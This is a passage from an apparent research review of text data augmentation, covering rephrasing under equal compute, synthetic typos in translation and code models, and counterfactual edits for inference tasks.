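*RePro* (2025) includes a comparison that counts the compute used for rephrasing. It rephrased a pool of 72 billion tokens of web text and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the result. The baseline run trained on the best 28.8 billion tokens from the same pool for four passes, or 115.2 billion tokens, which took as much compute as rephrasing and training combined in the other run. The rephrased data gave better results in all five categories of tasks. However, the two runs used different sets of documents, so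 *RePro* tests whether to improve poor text by rephrasing it or to repeat good text.

Roberts and colleagues held both the original documents and total compute equal. They count the arithmetic operations in a run as

C = 6ND + 4N′RD

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. Rephrasing with a model of N′ parameters adds 2N′ operations to process the original token and 2N′ to generate the new one. If the two models are the same size, a rephrased token takes 10N operations and a repeated one 6N, so a developer could train on five repeated tokens with the compute needed for three rephrased ones.

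The main test with limited data used five billion tokens of educational web text to train models of 550 million to three billion parameters. Each model's data was rephrased by a model of the same size that had been pretrained on the same text. A stronger model contributed only 1,000 example rewrites, so it could pass on little outside knowledge. Training compute ranged from the equivalent of 3 epochs to 24.

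At every model size, the best run with rephrasings had a lower loss on a broad set of test texts than the best run on originals alone. For the largest model, the best share of rephrased text rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. By the cost formula, the largest budget covered about 16 passes' worth of text instead of 24. Eleven or twelve of those were rephrasings, and fewer than five were passes over the originals, which is close to the point where earlier work found that repetition stops helping.

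The one exception was in question answering, the skill that Kimi Team measured. On these benchmarks, the three-billion-parameter model did best with originals alone at budgets of three and six epochs, and rephrasings helped only at larger budgets. The budgets also exclude pretraining the rephrasing model, which makes rephrasing look better than it should at small budgets. That pretraining took one pass over the text, which is a third of the smallest budget but only about 4% of the largest.

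Counting arithmetic operations may also underestimate the hardware time that generation takes in practice, since generation often uses hardware less efficiently than training does. For Maini and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives a ratio of generation compute to training compute of about one, well below the ratio they estimated in GPU-hours.

### Whether more repetition can catch up

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked how good a model can get from a fixed set of documents with unlimited compute. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and used a much larger model to rephrase the documents. They tuned the number of epochs and other settings separately for each method, deliberately letting the number of training steps differ. The best model trained on the originals alone reached a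 loss of 3.55 on new web text. With 32 rephrasings of each document, the loss was 3.41, which they estimated would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much original text. Further rephrasings seemed unlikely to help much.

Because the baseline already had its best number of epochs, more repetition would not have closed the gap. Copies can also help by allowing more training steps, a benefit that a control with equal steps would miss. In a variant of the method, Kim and colleagues joined all the rephrasings of a document into one long text. The best settings then allowed about five times as many training steps before overfitting, and the advantage over separate rephrasings grew with the number of copies. With the settings tuned for separate rephrasings, the advantage stayed roughly constant as copies were added.

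*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* is much less favorable to paraphrasing. It compares repeating documents with paraphrasing them, using the same originals, models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, and up to 16 paraphrases per document. It estimates the most new text each method could replace, ignoring the compute needed to generate the paraphrases. With 20 original tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. By extrapolation, the paper predicts that paraphrasing stops being effective at around seven billion parameters.

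Yet Roberts and colleagues found that rephrasing helped at 550 million parameters and above, even after counting the compute used to rephrase. The two groups mixed their data differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the paraphrase runs used each original only once, so with 16 paraphrases the originals made up a small part of training. Roberts and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, combined rephrasings with repeated originals and searched for the best mix. The test texts also differed. Both sets of results are consistent with repeating the originals a few times and then adding rephrasings, but not with replacing all repetition with rephrasing.

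Roberts and colleagues also cite a 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against the prediction about large models. At equal training tokens, replacing 32% of the text with rephrasings lowered its loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. But the experiment had plenty of original text, so it did not test repetition. The largest gain by far was on programming languages, and the model that wrote the rephrasings had trained on far more code than the original documents contained. Some of that model's knowledge probably reached the larger model through the rephrasings.

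### Errors from the rephrasing model

A rephrasing model can lose, correct or invent facts, and a model pretrained on the copies learns to predict whatever they contain. Maini and colleagues limited passages to 300 tokens because rephrasing longer ones often lost information. Kimi Team split long documents into short pieces and rephrased each with the preceding text as context. The team also checked whether each rephrased piece kept the meaning of its source, but reported no error rate and listed factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems.

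About 40% of the gain from rephrasing that Maini and colleagues reported on general benchmarks came from one test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. They suggest that the rephrasing model had corrected such misconceptions in the text. Such corrections make the new model more accurate, but they also mean that the copies differ from the originals in content as well as wording.

Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write the more realistic of their biographies from lists of facts, and details it invented are easy to find. It gave one person a husband and three children, and another an internship in a senator's office. The researchers checked that all six required facts were present, which does not catch additions. Maini and colleagues measured how similar 1,000 rephrasings were in overall meaning to the originals, but a wrong year would hardly affect such a score.

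*BeyondWeb* (2025) found that the quality of the rephrasing model did not predict the quality of its data, so using a better model does not reliably help. It also warns that naive methods can give little benefit or even do harm, at considerable cost. Using several rephrasings should help with random errors, since ten versions of a biography are unlikely to contain the same wrong date, whereas repeating one faulty version teaches its mistake every time. But it will not help if the rephrasing model adds the same misconception to every version.

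## Spelling errors and random edits in translation and code models

Misspellings are the easiest kind of surface variation to imitate, since a few lines of code can delete or swap letters. But people's spelling errors are not random, and collections of them are small. Two early machine translation studies reached different conclusions about whether training on random errors prepares a model for real ones.

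Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. The models built up each word from its letters. To test them, Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, then misspelled every word that had a recorded error, which changed about 40% of the German words. The German model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, fell from 34.8 on clean text to 14.0 on the misspelled text.

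They then replaced the training sentences with noisy versions, in which nearly every word had two letters swapped, its letters scrambled, or one letter changed to its neighbor on the keyboard. Each model got better at translating the kind of noise it was trained on. Training on keyboard typos, for example, raised the German score on keyboard typos from 6.4 to 33.3. On real misspellings, however, the models trained on synthetic noise scored between 13.4 and 15.6, about the same as the model trained on clean text. Even among the synthetic errors, training on one kind didn't always help with another. A model trained on fully scrambled words scored 33.4 on swapped letters, but a model trained on swaps scored 2.2 on scrambled words.

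Training on real misspellings worked far better, with a score of 34.6 on them, though it cut the score on clean text to 25.8. But the test was easy because the training and test errors came from the same list, which had about 2.5 misspellings for each of 1,344 German words. The model had probably seen most of the test errors already.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reported the opposite result on the same three languages and largely the same real misspellings. Their training code left each word unchanged with 60% probability and deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped a letter with 10% probability each. With as many real misspellings as possible in the test text, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, the French from 11.5 to 19.4 and the Czech from 16.6 to 18.9. Training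 on this noise recovered 50%, 28% and 21% of the quality lost to misspellings, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. Neither study enlarged its dataset, so neither result can be explained by more training examples.

### Which random errors matter

Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German models with one type of noise at a time, and with mixtures that left out one type at a time. These are the scores on text with the maximum number of real misspellings.

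| Noise type | Only this type | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |
| For comparison | 12.5 (no noise) | 23.3 (all four types) |

Deletion was by far the most useful type of synthetic error. Belinkov and Bisk had included neither deletion nor insertion, so none of their synthetic errors changed the length of a word. Yet they classed 32% of the about 40 real German errors they examined as omitted letters. Another 34% were phonetic errors, some of which also drop a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters, which forces the model to handle letters in unexpected positions.

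The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Without deletions, the 2019 mixture gained only 2.5 points over clean training. The best synthetic mixture in the earlier German experiments, which combined scrambled words and keyboard typos, had gained 1.6 points.

Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could and used one fixed noisy version of the data, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and drew new errors in every epoch. Neither study tested these choices separately. The table also doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because the training data had errors in 10% of words with one error type and 40% with all four. That could be why substitution looks slightly harmful alone but useful in the mixture.

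The benefit also depends heavily on how many errors the test contains. When real misspellings affected 39% of German words, training on noise added 10.9 points. At 10% of words it added 3.4, and at 2.4% it added 0.2, a difference a developer would hardly notice.

This may partly explain why the same training did almost nothing for social media text. On MTNT, a translation test made of Reddit posts, the score went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. Karpukhin and colleagues call this finding preliminary but offer a plausible explanation. Spelling errors are not especially common in MTNT, which differs from standard text more in its slang, new names, foreign words, grammar and emoticons. Many of its unusual spellings are also deliberate, such as "catho" for "catholique", and deleting one random letter does not produce spellings like these.

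Random typos seem to be equally poor preparation for changes of wording. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, tested translation models on sentences that language learners had phrased in many equivalent ways. For Portuguese, the original model scored 49.5. Fine-tuning on one human phrasing of each sentence raised this to 51.2, and adding nine copies of that phrasing with random character errors or changes of case raised it to 52.8. Fine-tuning on ten human phrasings instead raised it to 67.3. About half of the gain from fine-tuning with noisy copies therefore came from the clean phrasing. For Hungarian, adding the noisy copies lowered the score from 52.7 to 51.3.

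### Why copies help more against some errors than others

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* that adding transformed copies of the training data helps most against the perturbations a model handles worst. They applied eight perturbations to three text classification datasets. The perturbations included keyboard typos, shuffled words, stray capital letters and "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with digits. They tested three pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and one older network without pretraining.

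Let A₀ be a model's accuracy on clean test text after clean training, and A₁ the same model's accuracy on perturbed text. Let A₂ be the accuracy on perturbed text after training with perturbed copies added. Two of the measures are then simple differences:

robustness = A₁ − A₀

gain from copies = A₂ − A₁

Robustness is usually negative, and a lower value means a more sensitive model. The other measure, learnability, describes how easily a model learns to detect a perturbation. To compute it, the researchers replace the real labels with random ones, 0 or 1. They then perturb a fraction p of the training texts labeled 1 and train the model to predict the labels, so the perturbation is the only useful clue. Learnability at p is the model's accuracy on perturbed test texts labeled 1, minus its accuracy on the same texts unperturbed. The researchers repeat this for values of p from 0.1% to 100%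 and combine the results into one score, which is high if the model needs only a few examples to learn to detect the perturbation. On film reviews, leet spelling had the highest average score and changes to the spacing between words had the lowest.

Models were less robust to perturbations they could detect more easily, with rank correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on the three datasets. Training on copies with a perturbation also helped more when the perturbation was easier to detect, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the gains. The likely explanation is that an easily detected perturbation affects the model's predictions, and training on perturbed copies reduces that effect.

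The claim that copies help most where a model is most sensitive is partly true by construction, because A₁ appears in both formulas with opposite signs. If copies fully restored the clean accuracy, A₂ would equal A₀ and the gain would equal the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement doesn't fully explain the result, and their argument has some support because learnability is measured in separate training runs with random labels. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that the relationship between learnability and robustness is causal.

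A better measure would be the share of the loss that the copies recover. In the German translation results, this share was 15% at the lowest rate of misspellings, 54% at the middle rate and 50% at the highest. French lost more than German at the highest rate but recovered only 28%. A large loss leaves more to recover, but the copies may not recover most of it. The translation models were also tested on errors unlike those in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured each gain on the same perturbation they had added to the training data. Their results therefore cannot show whether copies with typos would help against, say, leet spelling.

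### Random edits and pretrained models

Random edits became popular because they improved small networks trained from scratch, but they do much less for the accuracy of pretrained models. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) added copies made by back-translation or random word edits. With 500 training examples, the better of the two methods raised accuracy by 1.1 points for BERT and 0.6 for XLNet, but lowered it by 0.1 for RoBERTa. Earlier experiments on networks without pretraining had found gains of 3.8 and 2.1 points from random edits. With all the training data, the effect on XLNet and RoBERTa was practically zero.

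Longpre and colleagues think that pretraining already supplies the variety that such edits are meant to add. The results fit this explanation, since BERT had the least pretraining of the three models and gained the most. Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, found similar results when they tested twelve kinds of edits with BERT and GPT-2. Training on full datasets plus their altered copies lowered both models' average scores for every kind of edit. With a tenth of the data, nine of the twelve helped BERT and none helped GPT-2.

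Both studies tested on clean text, so they do not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found gains for some of the same models on perturbed text.

Later work suggests that large-scale pretraining also provides substantial robustness to typos. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in a translation test and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error. For swapped letters in English-to-French translation, a conventional model trained only on that language pair would lose 71 points, compared with 22 for NLLB (a large multilingual model), 19 for Tower (a language model adapted for translation) and 4 for GPT-3.5. On clean text, all four scored within about a point of one another. Neither NLLB nor Tower used any technique designed for robustness.

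The reason is unclear. Size and multilingual training do not fully explain it, because another multilingual model, about as large as a smaller version of NLLB, did nearly as badly as the conventional model. Systems that handled synthetic errors better also translated social media posts better, but this could reflect their general quality. Peters and Martins still call it an open question whether training on synthetic errors helps with real ones.

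Pretrained language models still perform worse on misspelled text. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025), nine models with up to 13 billion parameters lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average when the test text contained real misspellings from Wikipedia edits. A developer would then need to know whether training a pretrained model on edited copies would recover losses of this size.

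### Six code models fine-tuned on edited instructions

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, offer some of the most direct evidence on this, because they compared edited and clean fine-tuning data of the same size. They used six code models with one to seven billion parameters, counting CodeLlama-7B twice because they ran it at two levels of numerical precision. The training data were 30,087 programming instructions with model answers. Nine kinds of edits altered the instructions at three levels:

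- character edits: typos, swapped letters and changes of case
- word edits: inserted synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings
- sentence edits: back-translation and rewriting in the past or future tense

The researchers fine-tuned 14 versions of each model. They trained one on clean instructions, nine on a single kind of edit each, three on a mixture of the edits at one level, and one on a mixture of all nine edits. The edited instructions replaced the originals, so the version trained on clean instructions is a matched control.

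The main test used 161 short Python problems from HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt after fine-tuning on clean instructions or on the mixture of all nine edits. The edited prompts in the test used the same mixture.

| Model | Clean prompts, clean training | Clean prompts, edited training | Edited prompts, clean training | Edited prompts, edited training |
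|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B (half precision) | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Average | 30.9 | 29.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Before any fine-tuning, the models solved an average of 26.1% of the clean prompts and 6.2% of the edited ones. Training on edited instructions raised the score on edited prompts by 20.6 points, but training on clean instructions raised it by 20.1. Oddly, four of the six models started out solving about 3% of the edited prompts, although their scores on clean prompts ranged from 15% to 29%. Perhaps the edits disturbed the format of the prompts as well as the wording, and any instruction training taught the models to handle both changes.

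The remaining half-point gain comes entirely from CodeLlama. Averaged over the other four models, training on edited instructions lowered the score on edited prompts by 0.6 points. CodeLlama was trained for five epochs, compared with two for the others, and at a learning rate 50 times as high. It may have overfitted to the wording of the unedited instructions, in which case the edited data would have had more overfitting to correct.

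Liu and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion because they judge robustness mainly by relative degradation, the drop in score from clean to edited prompts divided by the score on clean prompts. It averaged 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after clean training and 8.2% after edited training. But a model can improve on this measure by getting worse on clean prompts. Edited training narrowed the average gap between clean and edited prompts from 4.6 points to 3.1. Of that 1.5-point change, 1.0 came from lower scores on clean prompts and only 0.5 from higher scores on edited ones.

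### Matching and non-matching edits

The results for StarCoderBase-1B show how far training on one level of edit carried over to another.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean test | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
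| All nine edits | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

When training and test edits came from the same level, training on edited data beat training on clean data by about a point on character and sentence edits but lost by 1.9 points on word edits. When the levels differed, models trained on word edits or sentence edits did slightly better than the clean-trained model on character edits, but training on edited data did worse in the other four cases. In robotics, training on paraphrases has also left some weakness to typos. The mixture of all nine edits, which covered every level, was the only training set that matched or beat clean data at every level. One percentage point is fewer than two problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

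Relative degradation can hide worse performance. The model trained on word edits degraded by only 3.5% on word-edited prompts, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on clean data, yet it solved fewer of those prompts. Its degradation looked small because its score on clean prompts, the baseline for the measure, had fallen by 4.2 points.

The three kinds of character edits allow a small test of the sensitivity explanation. After clean training, StarCoderBase-1B lost 6.5 points to changes of case, 3.8 to typos and 2.6 to swapped letters. Training on the matching edit raised its score by 1.5 points on changes of case, but lowered it by 0.7 on typos and 1.9 on swaps. This is the order Zhang and colleagues would predict, but with one model and three edits it could be chance. The score on typos probably fell because the general harm of training on noisy instructions outweighed the small possible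 gain.

Keeping some clean examples may reduce that harm. Liu and colleagues varied the share of edited instructions from 0% to 100% and judged 50% to 70% to be the best compromise between robustness and performance on clean prompts, although the results did not change smoothly with the share. They also doubled the dataset with the share fixed at 60%, which reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models. Tripling the dataset reduced it little further. They did not test a clean dataset of double the size, so part of this benefit may have come from extra training.

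All the test edits came from the same nine generators as the training edits, so the study does not test transfer to people's real errors. The models are also small by current standards, and performance dropped notably in preliminary tests in Java and C++.

### Learning to read typos without learning to write them

Training on noisy text can teach a model to produce the noise. The translation models avoided this because only the source sentence contained errors and the loss covered only the clean translation. But many code models learn by predicting every token in a file, including the comments. If a transformation changes "largest" to "largst" in a comment, the ordinary loss rewards the model for predicting "largst".

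Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, prevent this by masking part of the loss:

L = − Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and mᵢ is 0 for tokens that an unnatural edit has changed or inserted and 1 for all others. The model isn't trained to predict the misspelled word "largst", but the word stays in the input, so the model still has to predict the next word after reading it. Renamed variables count fully toward the loss, because the code that follows should use the new name.

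Masking had a small effect in a test with a 350-million-parameter model. The researchers replaced a quarter of the training examples with edited versions and counted a problem as solved only if the model succeeded on all ten edited prompts. The model solved 10.6% of problems without masking and 11.1% with it. On clean prompts, the score went from 24.1% without masking to 23.8% with it, which gave no sign that masking protected ordinary performance, part of the reason for using it. Masking is still reasonable, since it takes almost no extra compute and the researchers did not count how often a model wrote typos of its own.

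*CodeFort* also supports the finding that fine-tuning on clean data produces most of the gain in robustness to edited instructions. When the natural-language description was edited, a six-billion-parameter model's worst-of-ten score was 12.8% before fine-tuning, 20.2% after training on clean code and 20.5% after training with edited examples. Clean training barely helped against edits to the code itself, such as renamed variables, so edited examples had much more room to improve the score. It was 2.6% after clean training and 27.7% after training with edited examples.

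## Edited sentences in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The usual labels are entailment (it follows), contradiction (it conflicts with the premise) and neutral (it could be true or false). Changing one word can preserve the label or change it, so the task suits both training data whose edits keep the original label and training data whose edits change it.

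| Version | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The nurse called the driver. | Entailment |
| Copy that keeps the label | The nurse phoned the driver. | Entailment |
| Edit that changes the label | The driver called the nurse. | Neutral |

The middle row is an ordinary transformed copy, which teaches the model to ignore the difference between "called" and "phoned". The bottom row teaches it to notice who called whom. Adding edits like this one, with their new labels, is the most common form of counterfactual data augmentation. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes copies that keep the label as a remedy for over-sensitivity, and edits that change it as a remedy for under-sensitivity.

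### Swapping subject and object

In MNLI, a standard training set for natural language inference, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise almost always follows from it, so a model can do well by relying on word overlap. BERT trained on MNLI scores 84% on ordinary MNLI examples, but it also labels "The actor saw the lawyer" as following from "The lawyer saw the actor". The HANS test set uses sentence templates to test for this shortcut. On HANS pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow, BERT's accuracy was 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

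Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried to correct this with a few edited examples. Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, discarded its premise, and paired the hypothesis with a version of itself that had the subject and object swapped. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Every such pair had the label neutral, which HANS counts as non-entailment. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to about 297,000 ordinary examples. They also tried several other edits, with these results on the same HANS pairs:

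| Added pairs | Label | 101 pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, then its inversion | Non-entailment | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Original premise, then inverted hypothesis | Non-entailment | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Original premise, then passive hypothesis | Unchanged | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Hypothesis, then its passive | Entailment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Hypothesis, then the passive of its inversion | Non-entailment | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
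| Both sentences with their words shuffled | Random | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Extra training cannot explain the gain, because even the largest set of edited sentences lengthened training by only 0.4%, and adding the same number of shuffled sentences had little effect. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84 throughout.

The choice of pair mattered a great deal. An inverted hypothesis often shares few words with its original premise, so pairing them gives only weak evidence against the shortcut. A sentence followed by its own passive and labeled as entailment is consistent with the shortcut. The third row is the closest to a transformed copy, and its scores reached only about chance level. Scores in several rows rise and fall irregularly with the number of pairs, and most settings had only five training runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

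Inversion also helped with constructions absent from the added pairs. Adding 1,215 pairs raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.89 on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply that the doctors saw the manager. On relative clauses, accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.83. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining, but that MNLI contained too few examples in which grammar mattered for the task.

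Accuracy on passive sentences rose only from 0.01 to 0.13. It rose only from 0.05 to 0.23 on pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise, as with the premise "The managers near the scientist shouted" and the hypothesis "The scientist shouted".

The model also began to reject too many valid inferences between overlapping sentences. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis and the hypothesis did follow, accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.77. Across all of HANS, accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.62, much less than the headline improvement. Some of the added labels were also wrong, because "the buyer met the seller" probably does imply "the seller met the buyer."

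### Why a model may neglect what the edits leave alone

Joshi and He argue that label-changing edits can teach a model to use only the features that were edited. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction. If the training data contain only the verb edit, "two" appears once with each label, so it seems irrelevant. The model may then miss the contradiction when the number changes.

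They formalize this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals μy plus random noise with variance one, so a larger μ means a more informative feature. Suppose the verb has μ = 0.6 and the number has μ = 0.8. A third feature, sentence length, has μ = 1 in training but is unrelated to the label in the test. Least-squares regression gives each feature the weight

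w = μ / (1 + sum of μ² over all features that still predict the label)

An edit to the verb changes the label and moves the verb feature to the average for its new class. The number and the length keep their old values, so across originals and edits together they no longer predict the label, and their weights fall to zero. The weights and test accuracies for this example are:

| Training data | Verb weight | Number weight | Length weight | Test accuracy |
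|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 76% |
| With verb edits | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| With number edits | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 79% |
| With edits that change both | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84% |

All three kinds of edit remove the misleading dependence on length, as intended. But verb edits also remove the number, and here that loss outweighs the benefit. In this setup, editing one feature does harm if that feature accounts for less than half of the summed μ² of the two real features. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 77%, but their proof treats the two features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Correcting this lowers the threshold to 50%, and the argument still holds.

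### Edits of unseen types

To test the argument on real text, they used crowd workers' edits to SNLI, another inference dataset. Each edit changed an example as little as possible to alter its label. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 unedited examples. Each column below gives accuracy on a test set of one type of edit and the matching originals.

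| Edits in training | Replaced words | Inserted words | Replaced phrases | Quantifiers | Negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words improved performance on replaced words but lowered it on all five other types of edit. Training on inserted words lowered performance on four of the other five, including a 14-point loss on negation. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because this broad category includes many of the other changes.

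However, much of the harm depends on which examples were in the training set. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, models trained on replaced words beat the average baseline on every unseen type, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, and models trained on replaced phrases also beat it on every type. Only training on inserted words still did clear harm, including a nine-point loss on negation.

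The harm also nearly disappeared when edits made up a small share of a larger dataset. With 700 edits among 7,000 examples, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points on any unseen type. In a similar test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, 683 replaced-word edits among 9,427 examples raised accuracy on every unseen type, by 1.7 to 11.8 points.

The share of edited examples in the training data explains much of the difference between the two studies. Min and colleagues mixed their edits into more than 200 times as many ordinary examples, which continued to reward the model for using other features. In the SNLI experiment, half of the training examples were edits of one type. The linear argument assumes one edit for every original, so it describes the SNLI experiment much better than Min and colleagues' study.

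When Joshi and He held the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. But collecting more edits from the same workers brought diminishing returns, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results. Pretraining also reduced the benefit. Training on edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0% for RoBERTa, which had more pretraining.

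Workers' habits can also create new shortcuts. Many workers produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the baseline.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the neglect of unedited features "myopia" and adds two constraints to the training objective to encourage the model to use a fuller set of features. It reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on unfamiliar data.

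### Clinical notes as if by another caregiver

"Counterfactual" can also describe copies that keep their labels. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) made copies of clinical notes, rewritten as if by a different caregiver, without changing the patient's condition. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a model can learn to predict a condition from a caregiver's writing style. That clue may be useless or misleading at another hospital.

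Their main clinical experiments did not rewrite the text. They changed each note's embedding, the list of numbers that a language model computes to represent it. To estimate the discharge summary that caregiver c would have produced for patient i, they found a similar patient j whose summary c had written, and calculated

estimated summary for i = earlier note for i + (summary for j − earlier note for j)

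The difference in brackets stands for what caregiver c typically adds. The two patients had to share an initial caregiver and have similar medications and laboratory results, so that the difference would reflect c's style more than the patient's illness.

The researchers trained on notes from a Boston hospital and tested on records from other institutions. Training on the copies raised precision in finding medical conditions by more than seven points and recall by more than eight at the new sites, with no gain at the original hospital. In a second task, detecting demographic details, the F1 score at the new site rose from 66.9 to 71.9. Extra examples that a language model wrote without matching patients gave 66.5, so additional data alone did not help. Giving more weight to under-represented combinations of caregiver and label, which requires no copies, raised the score to 70.0.

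Feder and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating, then tested a simple word-count classifier on reviews where this clue was unreliable. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with copies rewritten to change whether they mentioned food, but fell to 62% with unmatched rewrites. The comparison is uneven because there were 2,537 copies of the first kind and only 1,000 of the second.

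Rewriting a note can also remove the evidence for its label. In the researchers' illustration, GPT-4 made an invented discharge note more concise but dropped the patient's history of hypertension. If the classifier's task had been to detect hypertension, the rewritten note would have had the wrong label.

### Tests with newer models

Newer models still overlook some changes in meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered programming prompts for six frontier models and ran the resulting code on the tests for the original task. When the word "characters" became "phonemes", models still gave the usual solution, which splits text at spaces. With 90% of the prompt deleted, their code passed the original tests in 85% of cases. An ordinary robustness test would count this as success, although the models were probably filling in a familiar problem. (Chat models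 trained to resist misleading hints can lose useful sensitivity in a related way.)

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to measure similarity of meaning struggle when two sentences share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation. Instruction tuning did not necessarily remove the influence of shared words.

Recent experiments with label-changing edits use large models mainly to write the edits, and train much smaller models on them. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, edit inference examples in six languages. They then added the edits to the training data of a multilingual BERT. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English but fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili. The edits also enlarged the dataset, so extra training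 may account for some of the English gain.

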